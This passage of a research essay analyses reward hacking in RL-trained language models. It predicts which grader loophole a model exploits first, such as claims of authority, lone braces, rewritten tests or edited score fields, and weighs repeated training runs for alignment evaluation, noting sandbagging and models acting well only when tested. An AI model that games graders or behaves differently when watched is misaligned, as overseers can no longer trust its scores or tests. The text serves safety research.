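In one run, the grader accepted claims of authority on 61% of problems and promises of a proof on 90%. But the policy made claims of authority in 2.13% of its answers and promised a proof in only 0.59%. With 256 answers per update, the exposure, or expected number of accepted answers per update, was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 for claims of authority and 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4 for promised proofs. Claims of authority took hold at update 60 and promised proofs never did, although the grader's acceptance rates alone would have suggested the opposite.

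An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. Lyu and colleagues then recorded their predictions before training ten more models. In four of these runs, a rule blocked one kind of flawed answer, as if an engineer had fixed that loophole. In the other six, the fine-tuning data contained only two kinds of flawed answer, chosen so that the policy gave one more often but the grader accepted the other more often. The table shows how many times the highest-ranked kind of answer was the first exploit.

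| Ranked by | Main runs with an exploit (12) | One kind blocked (4) | Two kinds only (6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Grader's acceptance alone | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Policy's propensity alone | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the first exploit was neither the most accepted kind of answer nor the most common. But the 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned models, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent runs would. The six runs with two kinds of flawed answer are a stronger test because each had its own starting model and flawed answers made up only 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. In these six runs, however, the kind exploited first had 2.3 to 3.8 times the exposure of the other, so they don't show how well exposure predicts the first exploit when the two kinds have similar exposure.

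The one failed prediction suggests that exposure alone doesn't decide which loophole a run exploits first. The run first exploited a kind of flawed answer with only the third-highest exposure. The grader accepted the predicted kind on 30% of problems, but it also accepted 26% of all the starting policy's answers, so under GRPO the predicted kind had almost no advantage over an ordinary attempt.

Blocking a loophole delayed exploitation only briefly. When the rule blocked the kind of answer that had come to dominate the corresponding main run, another exploit took hold 10 or 20 updates later than the original had.

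Testing the grader alone still identifies most of the dangerous flaws. In the runs with the first four graders, when one exploited and one unexploited kind of answer were chosen at random, the exploited one had the higher acceptance rate 93.7% of the time and the higher exposure 97.4% of the time. Exposure is much better, however, at predicting which flaw a run will exploit first.

### How soon an exploit takes hold

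Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to onset. The curve that Lyu and colleagues fitted to the main runs predicts onset at about update 138 for an exposure of 2 and update 68 for an exposure of 4. One explanation is that an exploit needs a roughly fixed number of rewards to take hold, though the actual number varied from 234 to 804.

In all nine runs with recorded predictions where exposure correctly identified the first loophole exploited, onset fell within the predicted range, but the ranges were wide. For the run with claims of authority, the prediction was update 82, with a range from 44 to 153. Onset came early in all six runs with two kinds of flawed answer, at 62% to 73% of the central prediction.

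No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. In eight of nine runs with three graders that were not used to set this threshold, it correctly predicted whether an exploit would appear. One of those graders had 35 billion parameters and accepted a lone brace on 85% of problems but almost nothing else. For the run with this grader and the seed that gave braces the smallest share of the fine-tuning data, Lyu and colleagues predicted that no exploit would take hold in 300 updates, and none did.

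Exposure may also explain why the model in the grader study by Huang and colleagues exploited one grader but not another. They had fine-tuned a small grader to judge answers more accurately, and the model trained against it began to exploit it after about 450 updates. The model did not exploit the original grader, though that grader also accepted many flawed answers in tests. Huang and colleagues suggested that their model was too weak to find the original grader's flaws.

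Lyu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, based on how often each grader accepts a lone brace. The fine-tuned grader accepted one on 63% of problems and the original on 13%. With the same starting policies, all three runs on hard problems exploited the fine-tuned grader, but only one exploited the original. That was also the only run in which the original's highest exposure reached 1.92. Averaging over many symbols can hide this difference between the graders. In the earlier study, the fine-tuned grader accepted empty symbols 29.5% of the time on average, and the original 23.6%.

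A model can use some exploits while still doing the task. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B a bonus for a feature it could add to an otherwise good answer, such as self-praise or certain words. They trained one model for each of eight combinations of task and feature. Hacking began between updates 68 and 478 in six of the models. It never began in the other two, which the researchers attribute to the features being rare.

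Among the six runs that hacked, hacking tended to start earlier when the feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. In that case, ordinary training on the task can make the feature more common, in addition to any effect of the bonus. Exposure doesn't account for this, and with one run per combination, chance could explain some of the pattern.

### Why one exploit crowds out the rest

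Huang and colleagues' collapse theorem for GRPO and its relatives predicts that one strategy will take over, but not which one. Exposure helps predict which strategy takes over first. Under GRPO, a kind of answer becomes more common if the grader accepts it more often than the average answer in its group. At the start of the run with claims of authority, the grader accepted about 21% of answers overall, but it accepted claims of authority and promised proofs much more often. Claims of authority were more common than promised proofs, so they were rewarded more often.

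As claims of authority make up more of each group, the average acceptance rate approaches 61%. An honest attempt that the grader accepts 21% of the time then has an average advantage of about −0.77, so training makes it rarer, along with the kinds of flawed answer that have a low acceptance rate. A promised proof, which the grader accepts 90% of the time, would still have an average advantage of about +0.56, so it could replace claims of authority if the model still gives such answers.

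In that run, promised proofs had already disappeared from the model's answers, and claims of authority remained the main exploit until the end. A second run had the same settings but a different seed, which also changed the fine-tuning examples. Claims of authority also took hold first in that run, at update 50, but promised proofs followed at update 70 and had replaced them by update 300.

Timing could also vary widely between seeds. In another pair of runs, a lone brace took hold at update 40 in both. An empty opening phrase, which the grader accepted more often, took hold at update 50 in one run and update 170 in the other. An engineer checking the slower run would have found that the model's main exploit was the brace at update 150 and the opening phrase at update 300.

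Six of the 22 runs with an exploit later developed another, and each time the grader accepted the later kind of answer more often than the earlier one. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that the highest-reward strategy also eventually overtakes more common ones in the softmax model described earlier. Initial frequency therefore matters most in determining which exploit appears first, while reward matters most in determining the last.

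In real training, however, a better exploit can disappear before it spreads. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows this in a tiny artificial task with three equally correct answers. GRPO concentrated on one of them, and the others could not recover once they were too rare to be sampled. The outcome was more predictable when one answer started further ahead.

### Why only hard problems led to exploits

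None of the 12 runs on easy problems produced an exploit, even though some exposures were as high as 9.4. Each run had a counterpart on hard problems with the same grader and seed, and seven of those counterparts produced an exploit. The graders were no stricter on easy problems, accepting 14.7% of flawed answers in both sets.

The difference came from the honest answers. Early in training, the three vulnerable graders among the first four accepted 19% to 23% of all answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of all answers to easy ones. The table below uses typical values from these ranges to show what GRPO does with a flawed answer that the grader accepts 61% of the time. It assumes that every group of eight has the average acceptance rate.

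| | Hard problems | Easy problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all answers accepted | 21% | 64% |
| Advantage when the grader accepts the flawed answer | +1.81 | +0.70 |
| Advantage when the grader rejects it | −0.48 | −1.25 |
| Average advantage | +0.92 | −0.06 |

On hard problems, each success counts about 2.6 times as much. On easy problems, the flawed answer does slightly worse than an ordinary attempt, so training makes it rarer. Lyu and colleagues tried a score that weights propensity by this average advantage instead of by acceptance alone. This score separated exploited from unexploited kinds of answer better than exposure did, mainly because it ranked the flawed answers to easy problems lower.

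A flawed answer that the grader accepts 90% of the time would still have an average advantage of about +0.51 on these easy problems. It should therefore spread there too, but more slowly, and 300 updates may have been too few to see it. The two sets also differed in their mixture of sources as well as in difficulty.

This may explain why Wong and colleagues still saw hacking in six of their ten runs on easier problems. Their model hacked by rewriting the tests, which worked on every problem, so easier problems could slow the shift toward hacking but not reverse it.

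Harder problems may also make a model more likely to try an exploit, as well as raising the value of each success. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, without further training, on puzzles such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi. Most of them cheated more often as the puzzles became harder.

These results can be reconciled with the finding of Deng and colleagues that putting easy exercises first made hacking start earlier. Training only on easy problems leaves out the hard ones, whereas easy-first ordering groups all the hard exercises together, so nearly every update favours the exploit once training reaches them. In a random order, each update mixes hard exercises with easy ones that favour it less.

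Easy-first ordering does not necessarily delay the hard exercises for long. One pass through the 992 exercises takes 62 updates, and the study's 325 runs averaged about 230 updates. If each pass repeated the same order, the first block of hard exercises would have come within the first third of a typical run. The measurement may also exaggerate the effect, because Deng and colleagues define onset by the share of hacks among the current training answers. A batch of only hard exercises can reach 50% hacks while the model still hacks much less on easy ones. Testing every checkpoint on the same mixed set of exercises would show how much of the difference remains.

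### What exposure predicts for other training settings

Lyu and colleagues used one batch size, one learning rate and one policy size throughout. Their account leads to predictions about all three, but nobody has tested those predictions with several competing loopholes.

Doubling the number of prompts in a batch should leave the average growth of each exploit, and the order in which exploits appear, about the same. It doubles every exposure, but each update averages over the batch, so each rewarded answer counts half as much. The formula could therefore mislead readers into expecting onset in half the time.

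Luck would matter more with smaller batches, however. In the example with claims of authority and promised proofs, an engineer could cut the batch from 256 answers to 32. If propensities stayed at their starting values for the first ten updates, promised proofs would earn more rewards than claims of authority over those updates about 10% of the time, compared with well under 1% with batches of 256. Small batches should therefore produce more runs in which the first exploit is not the one with the highest exposure.

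A lower learning rate should delay all exploits by about the same factor without changing their average order. But it could change which exploit an engineer finds after a fixed number of updates. At half the learning rate, the opening phrase that took hold at update 170 might not do so until about update 340, after the run has ended, so a test of the finished model would find mostly lone braces.

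Network size does not appear in the formula, so it could affect the result only through the measured quantities. A larger model may give different flawed answers, and it will usually solve more problems honestly, which makes an imperfect exploit less rewarding on the same problems. These changes could work in opposite directions, so engineers would need to measure propensity again for each model size.

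*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that settled on different exploits in the same environment. The task was an arithmetic puzzle with a target number, and the model could edit both the puzzle and the program that checked its answer. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only with reinforcement learning cheated by changing the target. A 7-billion-parameter model, first fine-tuned on examples, about 1.2% of which contained cheating, almost always rewrote the checking program.

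Both tricks earned full reward, so the difference can't be explained by which one the grader accepted. The fine-tuning is the more likely cause, since the 7-billion-parameter model did not learn to cheat without it, but the models also differed in size. In a separate experiment with three small models, Khalifa and colleagues used 2,000 fine-tuning examples each time and varied the share that contained cheating from 5% to 20%. Hacking started latest with the smallest share, which is consistent with exposure to cheating making models hack sooner.

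### From planted flaws to natural ones

The main weakness of the exposure experiments is that the flawed answers were planted. If the policy had produced them only at its natural rates, combined exposure would have been below 0.03, even with a grader that accepted every flawed answer. At that exposure, extending the fitted curve far beyond the data puts onset after more than 11,000 updates. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 updates with twice as many answers in each, and at that batch size the same extrapolation puts onset at about 5,500 updates. The calculation is very rough and ignores the averaging that makes each answer count for less in a larger batch, but it suggests that 300 updates are too few to learn much about natural exploits in long runs.

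Rare flaws are also hard to measure. Lyu and colleagues estimated propensities from 4,000 answers per starting model and set of problems. A kind of answer that never appears in that sample could still have an exposure of up to 0.19. At that exposure, it would be too rare to matter in 300 updates, but by the same curve it could become established after about 1,600. Researchers at EleutherAI tried to estimate the rates of rare exploits without waiting for them to appear. They took reasoning from a copy of the model trained to cheat and used it to start the original model's answers. Early in training, their estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

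The list of 14 kinds of flawed answer may also be incomplete. A larger policy, or one trained on tasks other than maths questions with whole-number answers, could find an exploit that isn't on the list, and the ranking would then omit that exploit's exposure.

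## Should alignment evaluations be repeated across training configurations?

An alignment evaluation can support the claim that one set of weights behaves well, or the claim that a training recipe reliably produces models that behave well. Tests of the finished model are the most direct evidence for the first claim. The second requires testing models from several training runs, because one run can't show how often the same recipe would produce a model that behaves differently.

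In the experiment by Wong and colleagues, for example, the model learned to cheat in six of ten runs on the easier problems. An engineer who trained one of the other four models could test it thoroughly and correctly conclude that it doesn't cheat, but it would be a mistake to call the training recipe safe on that basis.

### Which decisions depend on the recipe

The decision to release a model depends mostly on its own weights, since users never use the models that other seeds would have produced. But test results apply only to the exact weights tested, and developers often change the weights afterwards. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large language model released in three numerical formats, two of which compress the weights to save memory. Reflection ran its safety tests on all three. The original refused or deflected 88.9% of harmful requests and the compressed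 versions 89.7% and 88.5%, so compression made little difference to this behaviour.

A developer who plans to retrain or scale up a model needs conclusions that hold for the training recipe, not just for one trained model. The new run will have a new seed and probably a larger network, more data or a longer schedule, so tests of the old weights are only indirect evidence about the new ones. Findings can fail to carry over even when the method looks similar. Højmark and colleagues found growing attention to the grader in o3, but vigji did not find it in Olmo 3.

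Engineers also rely on a claim about the training recipe when they test a safeguard on a small run and then use it in a large one. Suppose an exploit normally appears in 60% of runs, and an engineer trains one model with a new safeguard and sees no exploit. A useless safeguard would give the same result 40% of the time. With four runs, the chance of seeing no exploit with a useless safeguard falls below 3%. If the exploit normally appears in only 20% of runs, the engineer needs 14 clean runs to get that chance below 5%.

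Testing a safeguard therefore takes less compute where the exploit nearly always appears, as it did in all ten of Wong and colleagues' runs on hard problems. Engineers still have to show that the safeguard works in full-size training, which the small runs can't establish.

### The case for testing only the finished model

Only the released weights can do harm, so money spent on training other versions might be better spent on testing the version users will get. Full training runs are also expensive. Reflection trained Beam with reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, or about 7 million GPU-hours if all the GPUs ran throughout. Fourteen such runs would take nearly 100 million GPU-hours. By contrast, Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU-hours, on older chips, for all 325 of their runs.

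For a release decision, this argument is mostly right. But it assumes that the tests would detect the problem, and the recipe affects how reassuring a clean result is. Suppose a share *q* of runs learn an exploit, a test detects it with probability *d* when it is there, and the test never raises a false alarm. The chance that a model has the exploit even though it passed the test is

$$\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d) + (1-q)}$$

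| Share of runs that learn the exploit | If the test detects it 90% of the time | If the test detects it 50% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2.4% | 11% |
| 60% | 13% | 43% |
| 90% | 47% | 82% |

If a training recipe rarely leads to the exploit, passing a test that detects it 90% of the time is strong evidence that a model doesn't have it. If the recipe nearly always leads to the exploit, a model that passes the same test still has a 47% chance of having it. Raising the detection rate to 99% reduces that chance to about 8%, so the disagreement is partly about how good tests of finished models can become.

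By the same arithmetic, training many models and releasing one that passes is risky. If nine of ten models have the exploit and the test misses half of them, four or five models with the exploit would pass, along with the one without it. Repeated runs help a developer estimate how often a training recipe produces exploits, but using them to choose a model that passes favours exploits the test can't detect.

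Running more tests may not raise the detection rate, because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. To examine this in Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity review transcripts of its behavioural audit. A judge scored how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. It criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, more tests of the same kind will miss the same problems.

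Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to behave well only when tested. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, trained language models in four small environments with built-in loopholes. Some models learned to act safely only in situations that resembled tests. Others claimed that wrong answers were correct, copied text to raise an automatic score, or changed a score field they could reach. In some cases, performance on the official task stayed the same or improved as the exploit became more common, so ordinary performance scores would not have revealed it.

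The same study found that exploits could spread from one model to others trained on its answers. In several cases, exploits were also more persistent when learned through reinforcement learning than when copied from examples. Two models could therefore behave alike in a test but respond differently to later safety training. Knowing how each model learned the behaviour would help predict which is easier to correct.

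Repeated training runs can also improve the tests. If a model from another run of the same recipe learns to overwrite its test program, testers know to look for that behavior in the model they plan to release. One extra run may be enough for this, because testers don't need an accurate estimate of how often the exploit appears.

### How many runs would it take?

If an exploit appears in a share *p* of runs, the chance that *n* independent runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The number of runs needed rises quickly as exploits become rarer:

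| Share of runs with the exploit | Chance that one run misses it | Chance that five runs miss it | Runs needed to get below 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 299 |

These figures assume that the tests always detect the exploit when an agent has learned it. If they detect it only 80% of the time, an exploit that appears in 20% of runs takes 18 runs to find instead of 14. Even with a perfect test, ten clean runs are still compatible with an exploit that appears in about a quarter of runs.

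The discussion so far concerns a single configuration. To learn how the settings matter, researchers have to train several configurations, with several seeds for each. Testing every combination of four settings, such as batch size, learning rate, network size and number of updates, at three levels each would require 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 configurations. The compute estimates below assume ten seeds per configuration and 49 GPU-hours per run, the figure for Deng and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter runs.

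| Design | Configurations | Runs | GPU-hours | Runs at each new level of a setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every combination | 81 | 810 | about 40,000 | 270 |
| One setting at a time | 9 | 90 | about 4,400 | 10 |
| Nine balanced combinations | 9 | 90 | about 4,400 | 30 |

Varying one setting at a time takes little compute, but ten runs per level can be too few to distinguish a real effect from chance. If two of ten runs learn the exploit at one learning rate and six of ten at another, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 17% of the time. With the same proportions in 30 runs per level, the figure falls to about 0.3%.

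The balanced design changes several settings at once, using nine combinations chosen so that every pair of levels from two different settings appears together exactly once. This gives 30 runs per level without adding runs, but it works well only if the effects of the settings roughly add up. Some settings probably interact too strongly for that, since the best learning rate depends on the size of the network, and the sampling noise depends on learning rate and batch size together. A reasonable plan would be to start with the balanced design and then test every combination of the two settings that seem to matter most, which adds nine configurations if each setting has three levels.

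### Cheaper evidence about a recipe

Training a small model fourteen times at 49 GPU-hours per run takes 686 GPU-hours, about 0.01% of what Beam's reinforcement learning may have used. Developers can therefore train small models repeatedly, but at full scale they need substitutes for complete runs.

Testing intermediate checkpoints requires no extra training, and it can show whether an exploit is spreading. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the score from the weak grader kept rising until about the end of training. But the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at update 200, and by update 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain on that benchmark. With a stronger grader, the benchmark score was still improving at the last checkpoint. Testing only the final weak-grader model would have shown a modest improvement and missed the decline.

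Frequent checks can be expensive when they rely on strong AI judges, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a measure that needs none. They showed the model the grading rubric, had it write ten answers per question, and then compared how probable those answers were with and without the rubric in the prompt:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

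Here *ℓ* is the average log-probability of the word fragments in an answer. The gap is usually negative, and it moves towards zero as the model increasingly answers as if it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 updates of the peak in the independent judges' scores. That would be useful as a warning to stop training, although 100 updates is a wide margin for a run whose scores peak at around update 200.

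Engineers can also learn something about other seeds by restarting training from a late checkpoint with several new ones. Ten restarts that each repeat only the last tenth of training use about as much compute as one full run, but they would not reveal differences between seeds that arise earlier.

Small reference runs, like those behind Deng and colleagues' simulator, are more informative about the recipe as a whole. But the simulator was predicting a known exploit on the same exercises, and the effects of much larger jumps in model size may be harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists possible sudden changes in a model's tendencies with scale as a limitation of its own safety case.

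Developers can also measure exposure before training, as Lyu and colleagues did, but this ranks only the exploits that someone has thought to list.

Reflection used AI attackers to help find new loopholes. Some received a task together with its scoring rubric and looked for ways to earn credit without doing the work. Separate judges then checked the same work, one against the rubric and another against the real goal. When the two disagreed, Reflection treated the task as potentially exploitable, and it removed tasks with credible shortcuts until it had repaired them. This is a good way to find loopholes, but attackers that can see the rubric don't show how often the model would find the same loopholes by itself. That hardly matters if engineers can fix every loophole they find, but if they have to choose which to fix first, they also need to measure what the model does.

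### Forecasts from the starting checkpoint

Reflection also tried to forecast the effects of reinforcement learning by studying the model before that training began. Other developers had reported that most safety-relevant behaviours are already present by then, once the model has learned from example answers. Reflection found this starting checkpoint informative too, but reinforcement learning could still greatly change how common a behaviour was.

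The forecast needs two measurements. One is *π*, the share of answers that show some behaviour. The other is *g*, how much more reward those answers earn than the alternatives, measured in standard deviations within a group of answers to the same prompt. Under GRPO, answers with the behaviour have an average advantage of *g*(1 − *π*), and the others have an average advantage of −*gπ*. The push on each type is its advantage multiplied by its share of the answers. The difference between the two pushes gives the change in the behaviour's log-odds, *L*:

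$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

The constant *κη* sets how fast the model learns under the recipe. If 10% of answers use a rigid template and *g* is 1, the template's log-odds rise at a rate of 0.18*κη*. If only 1% do, the rate is about 0.02*κη*, a ninth as fast. If engineers change the reward so that *g* becomes −1, the template becomes rarer, and if *g* is close to zero, its frequency barely changes.

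Reflection calls this a replicator-type equation, but the equation behaves like the softmax rule described earlier, so it also predicts that rare exploits will be slow to spread.

Engineers measured *π* and *g* from a few dozen groups of scored answers before training. They fitted *κη* to one completed run and reused it for the others. The same reasoning gives a forecast for the reward itself:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$$

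where *σ<sub>R</sub>* is the standard deviation of the reward within a group. Reward rises quickly while answers to the same prompt earn very different scores, and stops rising once they all earn the same.

Reflection compared these reward forecasts with the results of 318 post-training runs. The correlation between the predicted and actual gains in each part of the reward was *r* = 0.79. It was *r* = 0.46 for a simpler forecast that used only the pass@k ceiling, which is roughly the best score the starting model can reach with *k* attempts at each task. Squaring the correlations suggests that the equation accounts for about 62% of the variation in gains, compared with 21% for the ceiling alone. This is impressive for a forecast with one fitted constant, though a high correlation does not rule out predictions that are consistently too high or too low.

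Both correlations concern gains in reward, so neither measures how well the method predicts exploits. For misbehaviour, Reflection reports that the equation predicted whether a behaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Its engineers used such predictions to reduce heavy use of templates and unnecessary formatting. These habits are common enough to show up in a small sample, but a rare exploit may not. In a sample of 40 groups of 16 answers, for example, an exploit that occurs in one of every 1,000 answers would have about a 53% chance of not appearing.

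A reward forecast can also be accurate while the model gets worse. Reflection's first recipe for making the model more helpful at first raised its score in a separate test of conversational quality, but that score collapsed as the model learned to exploit the AI judge that supplied the reward. The reward equation predicts the judge's scores, which can keep rising after quality starts to fall.

Another of Reflection's experiments shows why the starting model's score is not enough. The engineers rewrote the reasoning in some of the example answers to make it shorter and less formulaic. The new starting model scored the same as the old one on the conversation test, but it improved much faster under an identical reinforcement-learning recipe. Reflection found this surprising. The equation could account for it if the new examples increased the spread of rewards between answers, which the starting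 model's average score does not measure.

The equation describes the average path, so it doesn't show how often chance would lead a run somewhere else. It also doesn't explicitly include batch size. Reflection could still use its 318 runs to study this by checking how far apart runs with similar forecasts ended up.

### What developers and outside evaluators test now

Anthropic takes snapshots of its models at various points in training, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results from the final snapshots unless it states otherwise. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same weights with different safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the equivalent introductory section of the November card for their successors. The November card also has a section on reward hacking during training.

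Anthropic has tested partly trained models for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. According to an earlier card quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from a mixture that included two partly trained snapshots and the final model. Both snapshots came from the same training run as the final model, so the check could show whether sandbagging developed during that run, but not whether it would have developed in a run with another seed.

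Anthropic's *Risk Report* separates evidence about weights from evidence about recipes more clearly. It says that severe, widespread misalignment is unlikely given the results of the alignment assessment, which is evidence about the weights. It also says that the specific training processes were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such misalignment. The weaker wording seems right, because there is less direct evidence about the training process. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview drew on evaluations of the training environments and monitoring of the training data. These can reveal a loophole that many runs might exploit, even if the finished model passes its tests.

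The *Risk Report* also treats experience with earlier Anthropic models as evidence about new ones, which is a claim about a family of training recipes. If each earlier model came from one full run, five good models are weaker evidence than they sound, because an exploit that appears in 20% of independent runs would be absent from all five about a third of the time.

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. With so many tasks, the comparison is good evidence that one set of weights behaves better than the other in that setting. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, including the mix of pretraining data and how it graded answers during reinforcement learning. The comparison can't show which change helped, or how much of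 the improvement would recur if the model were trained again.

Outside evaluators can see even less of the training configuration when they have access only to a finished model. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days for its evaluation. Its capability tests used five tasks and focused on whether the model could speed up AI research, and it did not try to assess alignment. Testers with API access can sample a model's answers repeatedly, but they can't retrain it with another seed.

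Some of Anthropic's outside testers examine more than one version of a model. Under Anthropic's framework for complying with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, they may test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Comparing these versions can help show what the safety training changed, but testing two or three is not enough to measure how much full training runs vary.

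In a post about cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that reliably identifying the most concerning behaviours before release is still difficult, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. It has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour. All runs of a recipe share these environments, so fixing or removing them could reduce risk in future models as well as the current one.

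Developers may already have some of the repeated training runs that outsiders would need. Reflection did 318 post-training runs while developing one model, and testing saved checkpoints costs far less than training new ones. The runs were not clean repeats, since engineers often change the data or rewards between runs. They probably also share starting models, so they are not fully independent. Still, finding the same exploit in 60 of them would be a strong reason to look for it in the released weights. Developers could report such counts without publishing their training recipes.
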